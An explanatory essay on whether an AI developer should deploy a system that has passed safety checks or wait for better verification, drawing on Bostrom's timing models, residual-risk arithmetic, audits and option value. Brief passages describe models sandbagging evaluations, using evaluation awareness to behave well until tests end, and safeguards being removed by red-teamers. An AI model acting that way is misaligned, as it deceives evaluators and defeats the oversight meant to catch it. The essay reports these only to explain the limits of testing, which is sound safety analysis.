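# Deploying a Verified AI Before Rivals or Waiting for Better Verification

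## The choice and what "verified as safe" means

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the system. When a system passes, its developer must decide whether to deploy it immediately or wait for better tests. Makers of aircraft and medicines face the same kind of decision. It is harder in AI because nobody yet knows how often the tests miss a dangerous system, and because several companies are building similar systems, so a rival may launch first if one developer waits.

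A system is "verified as safe" once it has passed a stated set of safety checks, which does not guarantee that it is harmless. The residual risk is the probability that a system is unsafe despite passing, and much of the disagreement over when to deploy is about how large that risk is.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that can do much of the work of a medical research laboratory. It has passed every check in the company's safety plan. A rival that tests less thoroughly is about six months from finishing a similarly capable system. Better checks look feasible but would take a year or more to develop. The company can deploy now or wait for the better checks, in which case the rival will probably launch first.

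### The argument for deploying now

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his argument against long delay on this figure. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery on a heart patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient without it, and every month spent waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

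At that rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. The company in the example would be responsible for far fewer deaths, because its system would prevent only some of them, and if the rival launches a comparable system after six months, patients wait six months rather than a year. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Even so, he finds that under many of his assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than launch immediately.

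The other half of the argument for deploying concerns the rival. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious firms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. In the example, if the company waited, the public would still get a powerful system within six months, but a less tested one from the rival, and the company would have less money and less influence over what came next. Deploying first to stop a rival's launch or reduce its effect is called pre-emption.

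These two halves are somewhat in tension. If the rival's system is nearly as good, few people will die because of the company's delay, since patients can use the rival's. If the rival's system is dangerous, the case for launching early depends on whether doing so would hold the rival back.

### The argument for waiting

A pass from an immature test is weak evidence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Other dangers may arise only after testing. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that users can give a model new tools or train it further, and that researchers in red-teaming studies have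 removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200.

The other part of the argument is that some harms are permanent. A company that waits needlessly can still deploy next year, but it may be unable to undo the harm from deploying a dangerous system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore treats widespread, hard-to-reverse harms as a separate class. For these harms, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down the system.

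The deaths of Bostrom's patients during a delay are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot settle whether to wait. The argument for waiting also depends on the claim that the worst results of deploying would be far larger than the losses from delay, or would remove the chance to correct the mistake.

### What the checks cover

Capability tests measure what a system can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and those used for safety test, for instance, whether the system could assist a cyberattack. A low score is reassuring only if the system performed as well as it could, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation ("sandbagging"). Behavioural tests measure what a system tends to do, for example whether it lies when lying would help it finish a task. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and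 adapt their attacks to the system. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

In an audit, outsiders examine the company as well as its system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" narrowly, to mean checking whether a specific claim by the company is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring the system and the organisation. A full audit does both, using non-public information. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second involves deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, and the paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A change to the model or the software around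 it can also make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

A safety case uses such evidence in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British regulators first formally adopted the method for nuclear power in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI developers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. Engineers can argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of that argument. AI developers mostly argue that a finished system is safe because they looked for problems and found none. If the company in the example has a safety case of that kind, it adds little to the test results it contains.

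### How a passed test differs from a proof

None of these checks provides the mathematical certainty that the word "verification" suggests. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the difference in terms of logic. A program is safe if no input, over any number of steps, ever leads to a violation. That is a claim about all cases (the $\Pi_1$ of the title), so passing a finite list of tests doesn't prove it unless the list is known to cover every case. An attacker only has to show that a harmful input exists (a $\Sigma_1$ claim), which takes a single example. Real computers have finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one.

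A proof can show that a program is safe for every input, however long it runs. To do this, the prover finds a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out a safety violation. The guarantee still depends on four conditions that Kang and Kim list: the software that checks the proof must be sound, the underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by the word, and the mathematical model must match the system that the company deploys.

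The last two conditions are the hard ones for a general-purpose AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues would require a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. Nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers everything a medical research system might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work among research programmes and says verifiable world models are still hard to build. AI now writes many proofs, and proof-checking software rejects the invalid ones, but the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cautions.

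Partial guarantees exist. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method for verifying the outputs of a large language model, which most researchers had considered infeasible at that scale. The method resolves every output whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance and leaves rarer ones unresolved. The resulting bound applies to what the model writes and does not cover what happens when a laboratory acts on the text.

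### What a pass is worth in numbers

Without a proof of safety, passing the tests can only change the probability that a system is safe. If 100 of 1,000 systems like the company's are unsafe, the starting risk is 10%. If the tests miss 20% of the unsafe systems and pass 95% of the safe ones, 20 unsafe and 855 safe systems pass. The residual risk is then 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

If the tests miss 60% of unsafe systems, 60 unsafe systems pass alongside the same 855 safe ones, and the residual risk is about 6.6%. If the tests miss every unsafe system, all 100 pass and the risk is 10.5%. That is slightly above the 10% risk before testing, because the tests rejected 45 safe systems and no unsafe ones. Passing then provides almost no information about whether a system is safe. Unsafe models with good enough evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested, could produce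 this result by behaving well until the tests end.

In general, with a prior probability *p* that the system is unsafe, a miss rate *m* and a pass rate *s* for safe systems:

residual risk = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

The table keeps *s* at 95% and varies the other two.

| Prior risk | Tests miss 20% | Tests miss 60% | Tests miss all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
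| 50% | 17.4% | 38.7% | 51.3% |

These inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a frontier system. Two people who agree on how good the tests are can still disagree widely about the remaining risk because they started with different priors. Someone who starts out thinking a powerful new system is as likely as not to be unsafe should still be worried after it passes even the better test.

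More tests help only if they fail in different ways. A second, independent test with the same error rates would let through 4 of the 20 unsafe systems that passed the first, and the residual risk would fall to about 0.5%. If the second test misses unsafe systems for the same reasons as the first, all 20 pass again, and the company has paid for a test that doesn't reduce the risk.

### What would make the checks mature

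Bridge building shows how much more reliable a field can become as it matures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A mature verification framework (the tests, standards, auditors and decision rules) would let the company replace the guesses in the table with measurements. Its users would know its error rates, outsiders could reproduce its results, and everyone concerned would have agreed on what counts as a pass before seeing those results.

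Current practice falls short on all three. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Red-teaming results vary with who is on the team and what tools the model has. Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and there is no established way to validate that decision before release. Governments are not well placed to step in. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

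Outside auditing of American developers is only now starting. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a voluntary pact of September 2026 on independent audits and internal controls. The six companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and control standards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that says its system has passed an outside audit this winter is therefore relying on a very new auditing system.

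### Internal, limited and public deployment

The company can wait, or it can deploy the system in one of three ways. It can deploy it internally, for its own staff to use, perhaps for further AI research. It can release it to selected outsiders, such as a few hospitals and laboratories. Or it can release it publicly, to customers in general or to anyone.

An AI system can be risky even without a public launch. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits must cover internal deployment, because a system can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. Thieves could copy it, or it could misbehave on the company's own computers. Keeping it internal also means that patients benefit only from the company's own research. A limited release brings some of the medical benefit early and produces evidence from real use, which no pre-release test can supply. It also exposes fewer people than a full release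 if something goes wrong.

Public deployment is also a matter of degree. A company that offers its system through an online service can change, restrict or withdraw it. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy them, and the company cannot recall those copies.

### The questions on which the choice turns

As a rough rule, waiting is better when the fall in residual risk, multiplied by the harm an unsafe deployment would do, exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose a year's work cuts the miss rate in the example from 60% to 20%. The residual risk drops from 6.6% to 2.3%, a little over four percentage points. Waiting then pays if an unsafe deployment would do more than about 23 times as much harm as the delay would. (This ignores the cost of safe systems that the better test wrongly rejects.)

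People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about every quantity in it. They may differ on how large the residual risk is today, given what researchers know about the tests, how fast it falls with more work, and whether some of it falls only once people use the system. They may also differ on how much benefit would be lost by waiting, counting only benefits that no one else would supply in the meantime, and on whether the rival would launch at the same time regardless of what the company does. Finally, they may disagree about whether the company could still withdraw the system if it proved unsafe. A developer that would notice trouble within a day and could switch the system off risks much less harm than one that has published the weights, so the factor of 23 is harder to reach.

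## Models of how long to wait when there is no rival

The longer a company with no close rival waits, the safer its system should become, but the more people die of causes that the system might have prevented. Bostrom models this choice in detail in a working paper. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event after which either everyone dies at once or medicine becomes good enough to halt ageing. A medical research system would do much less good and probably much less harm, but the same reasoning applies.

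### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

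(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general formula uses hazard rates, here the chance per year that a person dies. Let *m*₀ be the hazard rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

If life became twice as good, the highest worthwhile risk would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. It depends much more on how far the launch would extend life. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

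On the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, Bostrom told readers that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The figure is only the risk at which two extreme options give the same life expectancy. Most of the paper is about a third option, launching later.

### Choosing a date

In the timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year as safety work advances. Meanwhile people die at a constant 2.5% a year, or one in 40. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

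*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) converts the yearly fall in risk into a continuous rate. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of *E* to zero gives the best date:

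*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now.

If a system starts with a 50% risk of catastrophe and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 5%, it is best not to wait.

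Slower safety progress doesn't always mean a longer wait. From a 50% starting risk, the best wait is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best course is to launch at once, because people would die faster than the system became safer. (A reader who recoded the model found one wrong entry in Bostrom's published table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years, and the table has 14.)

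### A simplified rule

A shorter calculation captures most of this. Suppose the risk *P* falls at a continuous rate *k*, and people die at a rate *m* while they wait. An extra year of waiting lowers the risk at launch by about *kP*. It also costs the lives of a fraction *m* of the population, who would otherwise have had a 1 − *P* chance of a good outcome. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first quantity is larger, so the developer should launch when

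*kP* = *m*(1 − *P*), or equivalently *P* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

This simplification ignores the value of the years people live before the launch and the small death rate after it. It also uses a continuous rate, so a risk that falls at 50% a year here falls somewhat more slowly than one that halves every year.

With *m* at 2.5% and *k* at 10%, the developer should launch when the risk falls to 20%, which takes about nine years if it starts at 50%. With *k* at 50%, it should launch when the risk falls to about 5%, after about five years. With *k* at 1%, it should launch at once, because the starting risk is already below the threshold of 71%.

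The medical research company could use the same rule. In the earlier example, a year's work cut its residual risk from 6.6% to 2.3%, a rate of about 105% a year. If the system would end nearly all deaths, and an unsafe one would kill everyone, the company should launch when the risk is about 2.3%, which means waiting almost exactly one year. If the system would prevent only a tenth of deaths, delay would lead to a tenth as many deaths, and the company should wait until the risk falls to about 0.24%, which would take about three years at the same pace of progress. But if an unsafe system would also kill only a tenth of the population, the two changes roughly cancel.

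The death rate matters as much as the rate of safety progress, and 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by the average person's 40 remaining years, which assumes a constant death rate. But at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of a world population of just over 8 billion dies each year, because most people are young enough that they will probably live for decades. The model therefore overstates deaths during a delay of a year or two about threefold. With *m* at 0.75% and *k* at 10%, a developer that starts at 50% risk should wait until the risk is 7%, which takes almost 20 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years.

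An average also hides disagreement between people. By the same rule, with *k* at 10%, a patient with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 50%. A healthy 20-year-old who considers only this year's 0.07% chance of dying should wait until the risk is below 1%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favor an earlier date.

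### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now. Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which reduces the value of later years simply because they are later. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a launch are worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years without a launch are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then drops from 97%, the paper's most striking number, to about 44%.

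If life after the launch would also be better, discounting can instead favor launching earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But with a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, it is better to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be. Above that level, waiting improves the chance of getting the better life faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

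The last refinement is risk aversion. Few people would bet their remaining life on a coin toss to double it. Bostrom models this by making utility proportional to discounted, quality-adjusted lifespan raised to the power 0.74, so each added year is worth a little less than the one before. Someone with this utility function would need about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. The exponent comes from health economists' estimates of how people value lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for lifespans of several centuries.

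The table gives the best wait in Bostrom's results for three starting points. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
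| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The waits in the middle column vary fairly little. In the last column, where safety work is slow, the wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about values that no experiment could settle.

### Why a short pause may be best

Safety work probably won't advance at a constant pace. Before a system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

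He calls the period before the system exists Phase 1 and splits the time after it into four parts. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (Phase 2a), then 25% a year for one year (2b), then 5% or 10% a year for five years (2c), and 2% a year after that (2d). If the system exists today and risk falls by 5% a year in Phase 2c, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

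Those durations match the ends of Phases 2a, 2b and 2c because, under the simplified rule, a sudden drop in *k* raises the risk at which launching becomes worthwhile, often above the current risk, and the pause ends. So the short pauses follow largely from the assumed lengths and speeds of the phases, which Bostrom chose for illustration, without measurements to base them on. If the rapid phase lasted three years, many of the recommended pauses would be longer.

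A short pause can also leave a great deal of risk. By the end of Phase 2b in this scenario, the risk that launching kills everyone has fallen only from 50% to about 26%. The best policy in the model is still to launch then, because further progress would be too slow to justify the deaths during a longer wait.

If the developer could also speed up Phase 1, it often should, since a year of work on the finished system reduces risk more than a year of work before it exists. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20% and early safety work reduces it by 5% a year. The best plan is to build the system as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The company in the example already has its system, so only the advice to pause before launch applies to it.

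The best length for the pause depends on the death rate during it. If almost-finished AI systems helped people make biological weapons or start wars, waiting would become more dangerous. In the scenario above with a 20% starting risk, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause, but Bostrom doubts that it would reduce deaths quickly, partly because clinical trials take time. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

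### Letting test results decide

The models so far assume that the developer knows how risky its system is. In practice the developer has to find out, and safety work both makes the system safer and reveals how safe it is. Bostrom's testing model treats these effects separately. The system's initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven values equally likely. The risk then falls through the phases as before. Each time it has dropped by another 20%, the developer runs a test. A system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*.

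After each test, the developer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A pass multiplies the probability of each risk level by 1 − *r*, a failure multiplies it by *r*, and the developer then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Leaving aside the underlying improvement, the average risk is 50% before any tests. One pass reduces it to about 20%, a second to about 12%, and a third to about 9%. A failure on the first test raises it to about 80%. Early passes mostly rule out systems with very high risk. Later passes add less, because a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five and one with a 5% risk passes 19 times in 20, so distinguishing them takes many tests.

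In this model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom computes this policy by treating the problem as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker never sees the true state (here, the level of risk) and has to infer it from signals. In the scenario where the system already exists and progress in Phase 2c is 5% a year, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that began at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that began at 99%. The developer delays even the low-risk system, not knowing at first that its risk is low.

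Bostrom also compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer that learns nothing from tests. In that scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in Phase 2c is 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The policy is still better overall, because fewer people die waiting. The gain in expected utility is below 4% in all eight scenarios, which he attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

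The model assumes that the most dangerous systems nearly always fail its tests and that each test is a new chance to catch them. But a dangerous system that can tell when it is being tested could pass every time, which would make repeated passes much weaker evidence of safety than they are in the model. The policy also helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on bad results, a condition Bostrom calls crucial.

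### Counting future generations

The analysis so far counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might live later. On that view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later lives. Ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less by comparison, since humanity continues after them, so the main danger in waiting is that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first.

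In the simplified rule, this replaces the 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies with the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. Nobody knows that second number, but 0.1% can serve as an illustration.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Rate at which AI risk falls | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person dies) | 1% | 71% | None |
| 2.5% (a person dies) | 10% | 20% | 9 years |
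| 2.5% (a person dies) | 50% | 5% | 5 years |
| 0.1% (humanity dies out) | 1% | 9% | 170 years |
| 0.1% (humanity dies out) | 10% | 1% | 39 years |
| 0.1% (humanity dies out) | 50% | 0.2% | 11 years |

If risk falls by 10% a year, counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 20% to 1% and lengthens the wait from nine years to 39. Two people who agree on every fact about the system could therefore differ by 30 years on how long to wait if only one of them counts future generations.

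Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among earlier work, looks for the launch date that maximises the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch itself. Superintelligence is valuable in this model because it could protect people from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in percentage terms, at the same rate as these background threats are reducing humanity's chance of survival. This is the simplified rule, with *m* now standing for the background risk. If that risk always stays above some level greater than zero, humanity will eventually die out unless it launches, so even a dangerous launch is eventually better than none.

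In this model, progress in safety research can lead a government to launch while the AI risk is still too high for humanity as a whole. A government that fears destruction in a war may use its own yearly risk of, say, 1%. With *k* at 10%, it would then launch at an AI risk of about 9%. If researchers found a technique that immediately cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch, although the best threshold for humanity is about 1%. Without the technique, it would have waited, at least for a while.

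*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the strongest form of the impersonal argument for putting safety before speed. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it loses a great deal of potential value. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should maximise safety, meaning the probability that humanity eventually develops the technology. If the universe's resources would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years.

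Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these two, and even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who recoded the timing model asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months in Bostrom's model and 11 years in the modified one. The longer wait would reduce the remaining life expectancy of people alive today from about 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The 10% is arbitrary, but the result shows that the life expectancy curve is fairly flat around its peak. Because a much longer wait reduces the life expectancy of people alive now relatively little in the model, the case for haste is weaker than the best dates suggest.

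### When the benefit is economic growth

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In a simplified version of the model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction, and people currently value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate exceeds the extinction risk multiplied by that ratio. At present 10% exceeds 6%, so the planner runs it. As people get richer, they have more to lose from dying and gain less from each further increase in consumption, so the ratio rises. If every 10% rise in consumption adds the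 same amount to wellbeing, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years and the planner stops, after a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years and a total risk of about 4%.

Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk becomes much larger in Jones's model if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on the medical benefits, and a system that mainly made people richer would justify much less risk.

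Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model to let the planner pause deployment and work on safety first. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. The code had returned solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. After the correction, a pause was worthwhile in some cases. This error and the wrong entry in Bostrom's table are reasons not to rely on any single figure from these models.

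### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. He thinks that putting off the impersonal analysis lets Bostrom argue for haste while denying that he recommends it. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He also fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

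Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complex ethics that is worth analysing separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the recoded model with a 10% sacrifice shows how much the difference matters. The paper's title states its assumption, but people can easily quote the surgery analogy and the phrase about harbours without it.

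Another reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second option. If future generations count at all, the first is arguably worse, since it may leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the second option would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. He also pointed to his later models, which take more into account, but the reader's comparison applies to those too, at whatever risk remains at launch.

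Some readers objected that the models omit two possible outcomes. A launch could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which many would consider worse than death, and the benefits of a successful launch might reach only the rich. Either possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

DaystarEld, a LessWrong user, raised the more technical problem that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates what would happen if the death rate fell, and says that a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, but he doesn't include the probability of one in his main results. If ordinary medicine halved the 2.5% death rate, the simplified rule would delay the launch until the risk fell to 11% instead of 20%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be 15 years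 instead of nine. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress on longevity has been slow and that new treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world, though he hoped that AI short of superintelligence could help.

A heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, but a developer that launches superintelligence takes a risk on behalf of everyone. Häggström argues that launching should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. When a reader complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but may still want an analysis of the tradeoffs, and that the same is true of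 AI, whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company may act on the result.

### How a pause could backfire

The models assume that someone can simply choose a deployment date. Bostrom lists many ways real pauses, or campaigns for them, could do harm. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Work could move to less careful developers, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. If computer hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when it ended, giving society no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Enforcing a pause might require a dangerously powerful state. Campaigns could also turn violent, or provoke AI companies into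 playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. A developer that only promises to wait another year can repeat that promise indefinitely. It can guard against this by committing in advance to launch once the risk falls to a given level.

Most of these dangers come from government bans and political movements and have little to do with a single company delaying its own product. Bostrom regards a pause in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions as relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. He estimated any developer's current lead at a few months. In his scenarios, a pause of that length would cover most or all of Phase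 2a, when safety work is fastest, but little of the year of useful work that follows.

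## Reversibility, learning and unknown probabilities

A developer benefits from learning more about its system during a pause only if it can still change its decision. In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wild land worked out the value of keeping a decision open, and several economists have since applied the idea to AI.

### Option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the average payoffs from clearing the forest and keeping it. It leaves out the possibility of keeping the forest for now, learning more and then deciding. The extra value of being able to decide later is called the option value.

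In an all-or-nothing choice, there is a reason to delay an irreversible action if its benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Other economists later found exceptions for choices that are a matter of degree, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, who summarise the early results in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), think the real exceptions are rare in practice.

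*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the argument holds even for someone who cares only about average payoffs. It does depend on learning, because delay gains nothing if more time cannot resolve the uncertainty, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis. There is little evidence on how large option values are. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered less than correctly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits.

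Irreversibility is hard to define. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. In economists' models, an action is irreversible to the extent that it limits later choices. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends on whether the effects would fade on their own and whether anyone could undo them. A company can switch off an online AI service in minutes, but it can't take back a dangerous recipe that the service has already given to a user.

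### A two-period example

Suppose the medical research company's system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. It has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case deploying it in either period does irreversible harm of 150. The company can deploy now, or wait one period for a perfect test and deploy only if the system passes.

Deploying now: (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 150) = 3

Waiting for the test: 0.9 × 10 = 9

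Waiting is better because the company gives up one period of benefits and avoids the harm entirely. An analyst who made only the first calculation would recommend deployment, because the result is positive.

If the company learned nothing by waiting, deploying later would be worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = −6. Deploying now would be better, at 3, because the company would run the same risk for twice the benefit. A company that had already waited would do best never to deploy, which is worth 0. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the test and the value of waiting without it, which here is 9 − 0 = 9.

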